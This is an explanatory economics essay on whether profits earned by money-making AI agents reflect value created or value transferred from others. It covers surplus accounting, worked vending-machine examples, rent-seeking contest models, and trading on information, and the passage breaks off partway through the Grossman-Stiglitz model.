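# When AI agents earn money: value created and value taken from others

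## What is the difference between creating value and taking it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. Some people give agents the goal of making money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes an example instruction from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform", with $100,000 to start. An agent could do this by finding goods that people wanted and could not easily get, by selling people bad goods, or by winning customers from a shop that served them just as well. The owner's bank statement would look the same in each case.

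Economists have tried for some three centuries to distinguish creating value from taking it, mostly in arguments about landlords, merchants and bankers. The physiocrats, an early school of economists, caused an outcry in the eighteenth century by calling landlords unproductive, as Mazzucato recounts in *The Value of Everything* (2018). Most economists now ask the narrower question of whether the people an activity affects, taken together, end up with more than they would have had without it. If they do, the activity creates value. If one party's gain only matches another's loss, it is a transfer.

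Distinguishing between creating value and taking it requires adding up everyone's gains in money. Revenue is the money a business takes in, and profit is what its owner has left after all costs. Customers gain too, though business accounts don't record it. CORE Econ's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers*, a chapter of a free online textbook, describes an invented carmaker and a buyer who would pay up to $34,000 for a car that costs $14,400 to build. A sale at any price between those figures leaves both better off, by a total of $19,600. At the firm's actual price of $27,200, the buyer gains $6,800, the consumer surplus, and the firm gains $12,800, the producer surplus. If the firm had charged $1,000 more and the buyer had still bought the car, $1,000 would have moved from the buyer to the firm and the total would have stayed at $19,600. The firm's profit is smaller than its producer surplus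 because it must also pay fixed costs, which do not vary with the number of cars.

Total surplus is everyone's gains from an activity minus everyone's losses, measured in money. It includes gains and losses to people who neither bought nor sold, such as neighbours bothered by a bakery's noise and smoke. That harm is an externality because the price of bread doesn't reflect it. Total surplus also includes rivals' gains and losses. When a seller gains sales only because a rival loses them, economists call it business stealing, though the term doesn't imply a crime.

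In this literature, rent means income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. An owner who would keep a machine running for $500 a month and gets $800 earns a rent of $300. That rent may come from a clever choice of site or from a bribe that keeps competitors out, so we can't tell from the rent alone whether the owner created anything.

For an AI agent, the whole account fits on one line:

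**change in total surplus = agent's profit + change for customers + change for suppliers + change for rivals + change for third parties**

Suppliers include workers and landlords, and third parties include neighbours and taxpayers. Each term in the sum is a group's gain or loss compared with what would have happened without the agent. Payments cancel out, because every dollar a customer pays is a loss in one term and a gain in another. The sum is therefore the value of the goods to the people who use them, minus the value of the resources that went into them.

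Dividing both sides by the profit gives the value created per dollar of profit, which is 1 plus the ratio of everyone else's net gain to the profit. It is above 1 when others gain on balance, 1 when their gains and losses cancel, 0 for a pure transfer, and negative when others lose more than the owner gains.

### Four vending machines with the same profit

Suppose an AI agent runs a drinks machine for a month. It sells 100 bottles at $3, pays a wholesaler $1 for each, and spends another $100 on floor space, electricity, restocking and its own computing. Revenue is $300 and profit is $100. The wholesaler and the landlord could have dealt with someone else on the same terms, so they neither gain nor lose.

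In the first version, the machine stands in a hospital corridor where nobody sold drinks before. Customers would have paid up to $4.50 a bottle on average, taking into account that they could walk to the nearest shop instead. Together they gain $150, and total surplus rises by $250.

Now put the machine beside an identical one that already sells those 100 bottles at the same price. The customers all switch, because the new machine is a step nearer the door. They get the same drink for the same money. The older machine's owner loses $300 of revenue, saves $100 on bottles, still pays $100 for the pitch and its upkeep, and so ends the month $200 worse off. Total surplus falls by $100: people drink what they drank before, and the building now has two machines to pay for. (If the rival could shed its fixed costs at once, it would lose only $100, and the agent's profit would be a pure transfer.)

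In the third version, the machine stands in a railway station, where few customers come twice, and the agent has bought bottles that spoiled in a hot warehouse. Nobody can tell before paying that the drinks are spoiled. Customers pay $3 each for drinks that turn out to be worth 50 cents to them, and they lose $250 in total.

The last version covers two months. Five machines in a town each sell 100 bottles a month at $3, and because bottles there cost $2 wholesale, each machine just covers its costs. The agent takes over one of the five and finds a supply route that cuts the wholesale cost to $1. In the first month it keeps the old price and earns $100. In the second, the operators of the other four machines copy the route, and competition pushes the price down to $2. The agent's profit falls to zero, and buyers save $1 on each of 500 bottles. If nobody would have found the route in those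 two months without the agent, total surplus rises by $600.

| Version | Agent's profit | Customers | Rivals | Total surplus | Value created per dollar of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unserved corridor | +$100 | +$150 | $0 | +$250 | 2.5 |
| Beside an identical machine | +$100 | $0 | −$200 | −$100 | −1 |
| Hidden defect | +$100 | −$250 | $0 | −$150 | −1.5 |
| Supply route that rivals copy | +$100 | +$500 | $0 | +$600 | 6 |

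The second version is a small case of a general result. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that a new firm's contribution to total surplus is roughly its profit minus the social value of the output its rivals give up. Each sale the older machine lost had brought in $3 and cost $1, which is where the $200 comes from. In their model, where each firm pays a set-up cost and all sell the same product, a market that would do best with three firms may attract seven, and one that would do best with eight may attract twenty-six. Product variety has the opposite effect, because a newcomer that sells something different gives customers a choice they value and cannot collect all of that value in its price. If the agent had stocked soup instead of the same soft drinks, its machine might have been worth having.

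### When profit tracks value

The agent earned nothing from the supply route in its second month, which was when the customers gained most. The textbook's carmaker example shows the same pattern on a larger scale. At its chosen price, the carmaker sells 32 cars and earns a profit of $329,600, while its buyers gain $204,800. On the same demand curve, a price near $15,700 would sell about 61 cars and roughly cover all costs. The buyers would then gain about $737,000, so the carmaker would create more value in total despite making almost no profit.

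Value created per dollar of profit is not much use for judging a business that breaks even. The ratio grows without limit as profit shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero, so one has to look at the surplus itself.

Makowski and Ostroy (1992) use Edwin Land's Polaroid camera as an example in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*. A sole producer with constant unit costs that sells at cost makes no profit, yet society could lose a great deal without it. They contrast this with perfect competition, by which they mean rivalry so severe that no single trader can move the price. They show that under such competition, a firm's profit exactly measures its social contribution.

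The surplus identity shows why. If customers can buy the same thing at the same price next door, they lose nothing when one firm disappears, so their term is zero. If suppliers can sell elsewhere on equal terms, theirs is zero too. Rivals whose price equals the cost of one more unit lose nothing when a sale goes to another firm. If outsiders are also unaffected, only the firm's profit is left. A baker with zero profit in such a market therefore contributes nothing that other bakers would not supply, even though bread as a whole is worth a great deal to the town.

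Four conditions do the work in this argument, and each of the ways in which they fail pushes profit off in a particular direction.

- **Informed buyers.** The spoiled drinks sold only because nobody could inspect them. Here profit overstates value.
- **Competition.** A seller without close rivals often leaves its customers a surplus that its profit does not include, as in the hospital corridor. Where rivals charge well above the cost of one more unit, a newcomer's profit may consist of their losses.
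- **No externalities.** Smoke makes profit too flattering a measure. A useful discovery that others pick up free of charge makes it too modest.
- **Enforceable property and contracts.** Without them an agent can profit by taking things or by breaking promises, and a maker of useful things may be unable to charge for them.

CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* lists similar requirements for an efficient market and warns that they are stringent. Most firms, for example, sell something a little different from their rivals' goods, and the buyer of a used car may not know whether it is roadworthy. But *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects to treating the theorem's long list of assumptions as proof that real markets cannot be efficient. Similarly, a missing condition in the case of profit is a reason to work out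 the other terms in the identity, which may turn out to be small.

AI agents could move markets closer to these conditions or further from them. Hadfield and Koh expect that agents acting as personal shoppers will compare prices and make searching easier, which should leave buyers better informed. They also point out that an agent may misjudge what its user wants. If such errors are random and independent, they cancel out in a large market. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or if a third party can manipulate their choices, prices stop reflecting what people want, and a seller's profit becomes weaker evidence that it has benefited anyone.

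### Limits of the criterion

Total surplus counts every dollar equally, no matter who holds it. If an agent earns $100 for a millionaire by overcharging a pensioner $90, total surplus rises by $10. CORE Econ notes that rich and poor buyers may value the same monetary gain very differently, and concludes that the sum of their gains reveals little about overall welfare, though it can still help compare outcomes within one market. One can give more weight to the losses of the poor, but someone has to choose the weights.

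A transaction that creates zero surplus can still matter morally. Picking a pocket and returning the wallet are both pure transfers, if we ignore the effort spent on stealing and on guarding against theft. A pure transfer can be just or unjust, but measuring surplus doesn't capture the difference.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. In the hospital corridor example, the agent created $250 of value. But if a second firm would otherwise have installed an identical machine on the same day at the same price, the customers would have had their drinks anyway, and the second firm would have had the $100. The agent's contribution would then be zero, even though it did the same things. Nobody observes the world without the agent, so any figure for the value it created depends on an estimate of what others would have done.

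Another problem with willingness to pay is that it takes people's wants as given. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) worries about AI systems that become very good at satisfying wants they helped create. Ruan would define value as a contribution to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise and with attention to who benefits, and would treat price and profit as only partial signals. This definition covers much that surplus omits. But Ruan deliberately gives no equation and leaves open whose flourishing counts and how to weigh its parts, so the theory cannot yet be used to rank even the four vending machines.

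Mazzucato has a different objection to the standard approach. She argues that if price determines value, anything that legally fetches a price counts as value creation. The reasoning is then circular, since productivity is used to explain people's income and that income is used to prove they are productive. She separates value creation, in which people, equipment and knowledge combine to produce new goods and services, from value extraction, which she defines as "moving around existing resources and outputs, and gaining disproportionately from the ensuing trade".

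Mazzucato's complaint about circularity is a good one, but it doesn't apply to surplus accounting, in which the spoiled drinks destroy value even though they sell for $3. Her own distinction is harder to apply. A vending machine produces no new drinks, and is useful mainly because it moves existing bottles from a warehouse to a corridor. Whether it extracts value therefore depends on the word "disproportionately", and people who disagree about what a trader deserves will disagree about who is extracting. Mazzucato accepts much of this. She writes that any definition of value is partly political, grants that merchants and financiers may be needed for production, and says she does not want a stark divide between productive and unproductive activities. Surplus accounting also involves judgements, above all the equal weight on every dollar. But these are set out before anything is added up, and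 anyone who rejects the equal weights can substitute others and recalculate.

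## What does competing for transfers cost, and what if AI makes it cheaper?

Pickpockets spend time they could have spent on other work, and people buy locks and zipped bags to stop them. Both use up resources without adding to the total that thieves and victims own. Economists call spending resources to obtain a transfer rent-seeking, and they have a fairly well-developed theory of how much of it to expect. An important result for AI agents is that if the effort of competing gets cheaper, the total spent on it may be just as high as before.

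### Monopolies, thieves and import licences

The theory grew out of a puzzle about monopoly. Suppose a town council gives one operator the only ferry licence. Under open competition, a crossing would sell for the $10 it costs to provide, and people would make 100 crossings a day. The licence-holder charges $12 and sells 80 a day. The passengers who still cross pay $160 more in total, which goes to the operator. Passengers also lose the benefit of the 20 crossings that no longer happen, and nobody gains it. That loss is about $20 if demand falls steadily as the price rises. On the usual price diagram, the $160 is a rectangle and the $20 is a triangle. In the 1950s, economists counted only the triangle as a cost to society, because the rectangle was a transfer.

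Estimates of the deadweight-loss triangles were tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two for monopoly in the United States, of 0.07% and 0.01% of national product. Some economists found this embarrassing. The abstract of Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008) quotes a colleague's warning that, unless someone re-examined the tools behind such estimates, people would conclude that economics had "ceased to be important".

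Tullock suggested that monopolies show low profits because they have already spent the money on getting their monopoly and keeping it. He doubted another proposed explanation, that firms sheltered from competition become inefficient and let their costs rise, because he didn't think owners would give up so much money. A firm that can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99 will do so, and its accounts will show a profit of $1. Low profits in monopolised industries were therefore no evidence that monopoly cost little. He compared this to theft, where thieves invest in stealing and victims invest in protection. Similarly, firms invest in winning government favours, and consumers may invest in blocking them.

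Anne Krueger named this rent seeking seven years later, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She studied countries that rationed imports by licence. A firm with a licence could buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price, so firms competed for licences in whatever way the rules rewarded. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, owners built capacity they didn't need. Where officials divided them among all the wholesalers who applied, too many small wholesalers opened. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital or hired officials' relatives.

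Krueger argued that people also spend resources competing for bribes, even though bribes look like pure transfers. If bribes make government posts lucrative, people will spend years getting the degrees those posts require, and some will stay unemployed while they try to get a post. She added that most people who seek rents do not think of themselves as rent-seekers, since they run ordinary businesses and pursuing licences is part of the job.

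Krueger estimated that rents were worth 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents people competed for. She thought it difficult, if not impossible, to observe how hard they competed.

Posner (1974) avoided this problem in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* by assuming that anyone can compete for a monopoly and that the cost of competing is constant. Rivals then keep spending until the expected profit from winning is gone, so the whole rectangle becomes a cost. Dissipation is the part of a contested prize that rivals use up in competing for it, and here it is full. In the ferry example, full dissipation raises the daily loss from $20 to $180. It also raises an earlier estimate of what monopoly cost the United States from 0.1% of national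 product to about 3.4%.

Posner said that nobody should take that figure seriously. The earlier estimate had inferred monopoly prices from unusually high profits, but on his own assumptions a firm that has paid for its monopoly earns only a normal return. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) also equated the cost of rent seeking with the value of the rents, and arrived at 30–45% of India's national product. Such estimates depend on the assumption that people spend as much to win rents as the rents are worth.

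James Buchanan's essay *Rent Seeking and Profit Seeking* (1980) asks why the same ambition does good in one setting and harm in another. An entrepreneur who brings out a new product earns a rent until rivals copy it and the gain passes to customers, as with the vending-machine supply route. If the entrepreneur instead persuades the government to grant an exclusive right to sell something, rivals cannot add to the supply and can compete only by spending money to get the right for themselves. It is therefore useful to ask what rivals would do to get a share of an AI agent's profit. If they would have to make more of something people want, or sell it for less, their rivalry creates value.

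### How much rivals spend

Tullock later proposed a simple model of such contests, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out in general form. It is easiest to picture as a raffle in which nobody gets a refund. Suppose *n* identical rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each unit of effort costs *c*. If rival *i* makes effort *eᵢ*, its chance of winning is

**pᵢ = eᵢʳ / (e₁ʳ + e₂ʳ + … + eₙʳ)**

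The exponent *r* measures how decisive effort is. At *r* = 0, effort doesn't affect who wins. At *r* = 1, the contest works like a raffle, and someone who makes a tenth of the total effort wins a tenth of the time. When *r* is very large, whoever makes the most effort almost always wins.

Each rival's expected profit is *pᵢV* − *ceᵢ*, and it pays to add effort until one more unit raises expected winnings by exactly what it costs. One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by (*r*/*eᵢ*) × *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Identical rivals end up making the same effort *e*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*, and *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) equals (*n* − 1)/*n*². Setting gain equal to cost gives

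**V × (r/e) × (n − 1)/n² = c**

and multiplying both sides by *e* gives each rival's spending:

**spending by each rival = c × e = r(n − 1)V/n²**

**spending by all together = r(n − 1)V/n**

These formulas hold only while taking part is at least as good as staying out. Each rival expects to win *V*/*n* and won't spend more than that, so *r* can be at most *n*/(*n* − 1), a limit that appears in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). The limit is 2 with two rivals and about 1.11 with ten. Above it the formulas no longer make sense. For example, with two rivals and *r* = 3, total spending would be 150% of the prize. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) found that rational rivals would instead vary their effort at random, and that their combined spending would on average be no more than the prize.

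Take a prize of $1 million and *r* = 1, and suppose that the prize is a pure transfer from taxpayers.

| Rivals | Each spends | All together spend | Their combined expected profit | Change in total surplus | Value created per dollar of combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | −$500,000 | −1 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 | −$900,000 | −9 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $10,000 | −$990,000 | −99 |

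In a contest for a transfer, profits shrink as the rivals waste more on competing. Low profits there mean that the rivals have spent the gains on the contest, whereas in a competitive market for bread they mean that the gains have gone to customers. We can therefore learn little from a low profit until we know which kind of competition produced it. A single winner's profit is even less informative, because it leaves out the losers' spending. With ten rivals, the winner clears $910,000 and the other nine lose $90,000 each.

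### What happens when effort gets cheaper

Neither spending formula includes the cost of effort, *c*, so cheaper effort doesn't change how much competitors spend. Suppose two firms compete for a $1 million subsidy by submitting supporting analysis, and an hour of an analyst's time costs $100. Each firm buys 2,500 hours, spending $250,000, and wins half the time. If AI agents can then do an hour's worth of the same analysis for $1, each firm buys the equivalent of 250,000 hours, but still spends $250,000 and still wins half the time.

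The result holds because only relative effort counts. Corchón points out that the odds in this type of contest are the same whether effort is measured in hours or minutes, and a fall in the cost of effort is mathematically the same as a change of units. He also says that this is harder to interpret when effort means the quality of the work. A good argument might sway an official in a way that a hundred repetitions of it could not.

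How far the result applies to real contests depends partly on how people choose the winners. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) considers a model in which luck is random noise of a given size, so the absolute amount of effort matters, and cost rises with the square of effort. Halving the cost parameter in that model doubles total spending. Unchanged spending is therefore a middle case, and in some contests cheaper effort raises total spending.

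The formulas also take the number of rivals as given. Corchón lets people choose between entering a contest and earning a fixed return from productive work. At *r* = 1, they enter until their number equals the square root of the ratio of the prize to that return. If each could earn $40,000 elsewhere, five people enter a contest for $1 million and spend $800,000 in total. If each could earn only $10,000, ten enter and spend $900,000. Someone whose AI agent handles the whole application gives up very little productive work by entering, so more people are likely to enter. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect a similar effect in markets generally. They argue that agents will cut transaction costs (the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing deals) and will make many things worth attempting that nobody would have bothered with before.

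In the subsidy example, the official now receives a hundred times as much analysis, and the contest model doesn't count the time needed to read it. Shahidi and colleagues call this problem congestion. They also expect it on websites, where agents' visits will load servers that the owner pays for, and they mention a service that lets owners charge automated visitors by the page. The official might also respond by skimming or ignoring the analysis. In the model, that lowers *r*, and spending falls in proportion.

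If AI companies charge far more than it costs them to run their models, part of the firms' $500,000 is a transfer to the AI companies rather than resources used up. Krueger's argument about bribes applies here too, since other companies will spend resources trying to get that income.

### What happens when only one side has it

Suppose now that one of the two firms gets the cheap effort first. Take *r* = 1 again, and call the two firms' costs per unit of effort *c₁* and *c₂*. Corchón's formulas for unequal rivals give

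**first firm's chance of winning = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)**

**spending by each firm = V × c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²**

If each unit of effort costs the first firm one ninth of what it costs the second, the first firm wins 90% of the time. Each firm spends 9% of the prize, so together they spend only 18%. The second firm has little to gain by trying harder, and the first needn't do much to stay ahead.

| Who uses AI | First firm's expected profit | Second firm's expected profit | Total spending |
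|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| First firm only | $810,000 | $10,000 | $180,000 |
| Both | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |

AI reduces the waste while the first firm keeps its lead. That firm gains $560,000, of which $240,000 is its rival's loss and $320,000 is a saving in effort. The saving disappears once the second firm buys the same tools.

The second firm has a strong reason to adopt the AI system too, because catching up is worth $240,000 to it. Suppose setting up the system costs each firm $100,000. Each firm then does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, but once both have adopted it, each is $100,000 worse off than when neither had it. An early user's profits are therefore a poor guide to what a technology will be worth once everyone has it, at least in contests like this.

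Negotiation may be one of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite preliminary work in which more capable AI assistants got better deals for their users. They think this could escalate into "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain faster and faster. They also suggest a more favourable interpretation, in which the extra computing goes into working out what people want and reaching agreement. Each description could be right about different bargains. If two agents haggle over the price of a house that will be sold anyway, more bargaining only moves money between buyer and seller. But they create value if they discover that the seller would like to stay an extra month and the buyer doesn't mind. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, counted bargaining, along with theft, war and government redistribution, among the settings where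 people invest in getting transfers or resisting them.

### Job applications

Competition for jobs is only partly competition for a transfer. An employer and an applicant both gain when the applicant suits the job, so effort that helps employers choose well has some social value. With language models, applicants can produce a tailored cover letter with almost no effort. Shahidi and colleagues blame the fact that applying is now much easier for excessive congestion in the labour market, where many firms report several times as many applications as in previous years.

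A field experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton had more encouraging results. On an online labour market with nearly half a million jobseekers, the researchers gave one group algorithmic help with the writing in their résumés. Those jobseekers were 8% more likely to be hired, and their employers seemed no less satisfied. The researchers think clearer writing helped employers see what applicants could do. Shahidi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such help works.

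That may well be part of it. But the comparison is between applicants with and without help in the same market, so some of the extra hires may have come at the expense of those without it. Similarly, the first firm in the subsidy contest looked much better off while its rival lacked AI.

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies a market where everyone has the tools, using data from the freelancing site Freelancer.com. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for a worker who had sent a tailored application before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth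 14% more often. These percentages are simulated, and employers who can no longer rely on written applications may find another way to tell applicants apart. But the change in what employers would pay for is in the data, and it is what one would expect if written applications had stopped being informative.

In contest terms, *r* has fallen for cover letters, so applicants should eventually put less effort into them. This saves effort, but the quality of matches between applicants and jobs suffers. Corchón notes that an unequal contest can favour efficiency, because contestants with lower costs or more to gain make more effort and win more often. A tailored letter worked as a signal as long as good candidates found it easier to write, and AI has made it equally easy for everyone.

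Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by once again making applications and posts harder to submit, through fees, limits or proof that a person wrote them. They do not dwell on one advantage of a fee, which is that someone else receives the money. A $5 application fee goes to the platform or, if the rules say so, to the employers who read the applications, while the time spent writing a letter benefits no one else. A fee can therefore discourage mass applications without wasting $5 worth of time or other resources. However, it is hardest on applicants with no money, who may most need to apply widely. Shahidi and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting agents rank thousands of jobs by what their users have said they want and having an algorithm match applicants with employers, which would replace some of the competition.

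### Insurance claims and lawsuits

An insurance dispute is a contest over a sum of money, usually between unequal sides. The insurer handles thousands of claims and has staff and software for them, while the patient may be ill and writing an appeal for the first time. The patient's effort helps enforce the contract, so it isn't mere rent-seeking. Enforceable contracts are one of the conditions for profit to track value, and an insurer that never had to pay valid claims would be selling something close to the spoiled drinks.

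The contest model can take account of who is in the right. Corchón describes a version in which each side starts with some chance of winning before either makes an effort. If both sides face the same costs and have the same sum at stake, their efforts offset each other and the odds don't change. So if the starting odds reflect the merits, equal access to cheap effort leaves each side with the chance of winning that the merits alone would give it.

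Combining these starting odds with unequal costs shows what AI might do. Suppose $10,000 is at stake and *r* = 1. On its merits, a strong claim would succeed 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. At first, each unit of effort costs the patient nine times what it costs the insurer. Then an AI agent lowers the patient's cost per unit to the insurer's level.

| Claim | Patient's chance of winning, before | Total spending, before | Patient's chance of winning, after | Total spending, after |
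|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | $5,000 | 90% | $1,800 |
| Weak | 1% | $240 | 10% | $1,800 |

AI makes the outcome fairer and the dispute cheaper when a claim is strong, because the insurer concedes a case it could previously have fought with an even chance of winning. But it also creates disputes over weak claims that hardly anyone would have pursued before. On these figures, total spending falls if more than about a third of claims are strong. Cheap appeals could easily raise the share of weak claims, though, since people with weak claims gain most from filing appeals they would once have avoided. The calculation also assumes that whoever decides the appeals can still recognise a good case when there are many more to review.

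Lawsuits have much the same structure, with legal fees as the effort, and they often run over several rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of contests with successive battles, rivals together spend less than the full value of the prize on average. The upper limit on this average spending gets closer to the full value as the minimum number of battles needed to end the contest grows. If cheap AI-drafted motions led courts to add stages that both sides had to go through, the limit would rise, though actual spending might stay well below it.

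### Where the talent goes

Competing for transfers also uses up capable people's time. William Baumol argued in *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990) that societies differ more in what their enterprising people find worth doing than in how many such people they have. In imperial China, ambitious families put their sons through years of study for the civil service examinations because office brought wealth and standing that trade did not. Krueger's applicants for government posts, who earned degrees and went through spells of unemployment, were responding to similar incentives.

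In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argued that if the ablest people go into rent-seeking because it pays best, productive industries lose the people who would have improved them. They compared countries and found that those with a larger share of students in engineering grew faster, while those with a larger share in law grew more slowly. This evidence is suggestive at most, because lawyers also write the contracts that let engineers do business, and a country that is already growing fast may attract more people into engineering.

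Copying an AI agent that drafts lobbying material does not take a gifted engineer away from other work, which should make the problem less serious, though the copies use chips and electricity that could be used for other things. But an AI agent can switch from designing a product to filing subsidy claims in an afternoon, while people take years to change profession. If Baumol is right that the rules determine where enterprise goes, AI agents told to make money will respond to those rules faster than people have.

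In Corchón's model, more people enter contests when productive work pays less. He uses this to explain why a country that discovers a natural resource can end up little better off, because returns in production fall and people move into fighting over what there is. If AI reduced what people could earn by making things but didn't change the value of licences, subsidies and court awards, more people would probably compete for them.

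### How much rivals really spend

People often spend very little competing for very valuable prizes, which is the most awkward fact for this theory. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, call this the Tullock paradox. Their main example is lobbying, where spending is often a small fraction of what is at stake. They list several explanations from other economists. Rivals may dislike risk, value the prize differently, or not know how many others are competing. When a favour would benefit a whole industry, each firm may leave the lobbying to the rest.

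In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people tend to spend too much. Baye and colleagues discuss one in which two players competed for $8. At *r* = 1, theory predicted total spending of 50% of the prize, and the players spent 56%. At *r* = 3 they spent 84%, which was far below the 150% that the experimenters had wrongly expected but within the limit that Baye and colleagues derived. Dickson and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the laboratory results with those from lobbying. If each extra dollar won matters less than the one before, rivals will spend more relative to the prize when the prize is small. Other economists think laboratory players overspend because they enjoy winning or make mistakes.

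Full dissipation is therefore a bad default assumption. In a contest between two firms where effort has little influence, say *r* = 0.2, the formula gives total spending of only 10% of the prize. But AI may remove some of the reasons for restraint. If firms spend little on lobbying because organising a thousand of them and dividing the bill is a nuisance, agents that make organising easier could bring spending closer to the value of the prize. Nobody yet knows how large this effect would be, and in some cases it would be welcome, since consumers usually find it hardest to organise.

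Many contests also produce something useful. Rivals for a research grant write plans that may improve their research, and competitors for a patent make inventions. Corchón writes that a government that cared about welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest. Rivals can still put too many resources into a useful contest. Posner mentions an old criticism of patents, that the prospect of a monopoly draws more resources into invention than go into activities earning an ordinary return.

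Temporary rents are even harder to classify. Few people would pay to develop a new drug without some period of high profit, so it would be a mistake to count that profit as waste. But the reward can be far larger than the contribution. Suppose an AI agent finds a drug one day before a rival's agent would have, and the agent's owner gets a patent worth $100 million. Even if the drug saves thousands of lives, the agent's own contribution is that patients get it a day earlier. Traders who race to act on the same news are in a similar position.

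## When do trading profits pay for something useful?

When a trader buys a share at $10 and sells it at $11, whoever sold at $10 misses out on a dollar. Measured against the market as a whole, one trader's gain is another's loss, and after costs traders as a group fall behind the market. Yet trading may do a lot for people who never trade. Prices help farmers decide what to plant and lenders decide which firms to back. Having many traders ready to deal also creates liquidity, which lets a household that needs its savings sell quickly at a fair price. An AI agent's trading profit comes from other traders, so whether the agent created value depends on what its trading did for everyone else.

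### News that will come out anyway

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will eventually know, such as next week's weather. Discovery is finding something that would have stayed hidden unless somebody looked, such as the properties of a new alloy.

Hirshleifer illustrated foreknowledge with a community where each person owns claims on 100 units of corn now and, next year, 200 units if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade these claims, but they cannot store or plant anything. At the prices he derives, a unit of good-harvest corn costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a unit of bad-harvest corn costs 0.5. Then one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. That person sells their 80 units of bad-harvest corn, which they know will be worthless,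 for 40 units of present corn, and uses those to buy 133 more units of good-harvest corn. Everyone else together will have 133 fewer units next year. If everyone had heard the news at once, prices would have changed, but nobody would have eaten any more or less. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though one person would pay a lot to learn it secretly.

Foreknowledge becomes useful to the community once people can act on it. In Hirshleifer's next example, everyone can invest one unit of present corn to get 2.5 extra units, but must choose whether the investment pays off only in a good year or only in a bad one. At the original prices the bad-year investment pays better, so everyone chooses it. A public forecast of a good harvest would switch them all to the good-year investment, and the corn would no longer be wasted. But someone who knows the forecast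 privately will still invest for the bad year, because other people will buy the useless claim to bad-year corn at the old price. Traders do have a reason to share the forecast once they have bought, because they then profit by telling everyone.

Discovery can also pay more than it is worth. Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, spent years trying to enforce his patent and largely failed. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could instead have speculated on cotton, land or shipping, since he knew before anyone else how the machine would affect their prices. An inventor who collected the full benefit of an invention through a patent and also traded on the news would earn more than the invention was worth. Price changes also need not be proportional to benefits. A slightly better locomotive might lead a railway to choose another route, and land values along both routes could change by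 far more than the railway saved.

Suppose an AI agent spends $300 on research and then makes $1,000 at other traders' expense, for a profit of $700. It could do this in at least four ways:

- It learns the official wheat harvest figure an hour before its release. Nobody plants, stores or eats differently during that hour.
- It works out the figure two months early. Its buying raises the price, so merchants keep back 2,000 bushels for the lean months, when each is worth 80 cents more to consumers after storage costs.
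- It tests a forgotten wheat variety, finds that it resists a fungus, buys shares in the seed company and publishes the result. Growers save $10,000 worth of wheat that they would otherwise have lost.
- It finds a railway route that is $100 cheaper to build, and trades on the land.

| What the agent learned | Agent's profit | Other traders | Everyone else | Total surplus | Value created per dollar of profit |
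|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, an hour early | +$700 | −$1,000 | $0 | −$300 | −0.4 |
| Harvest, two months early | +$700 | −$1,000 | +$1,600 | +$1,300 | 1.9 |
| Resistant wheat | +$700 | −$1,000 | +$10,000 | +$9,700 | 13.9 |
| Cheaper railway route | +$700 | −$1,000 | +$100 | −$200 | −0.3 |

### Paying for accurate prices

If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, traders who paid for research could not earn the money back. They would stop paying for it, and prices would become less accurate. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), and concluded that prices have to be inaccurate enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

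In their model, some traders pay a cost *c* to learn part of what will determine an asset's value, and the rest look only at its price. Other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and this random trading stops the price from giving away everything the researchers know. Traders go on paying for research until the two groups do equally well, which happens when

**uncertainty for someone who sees only the price / uncertainty for a researcher = e^(2ac)**

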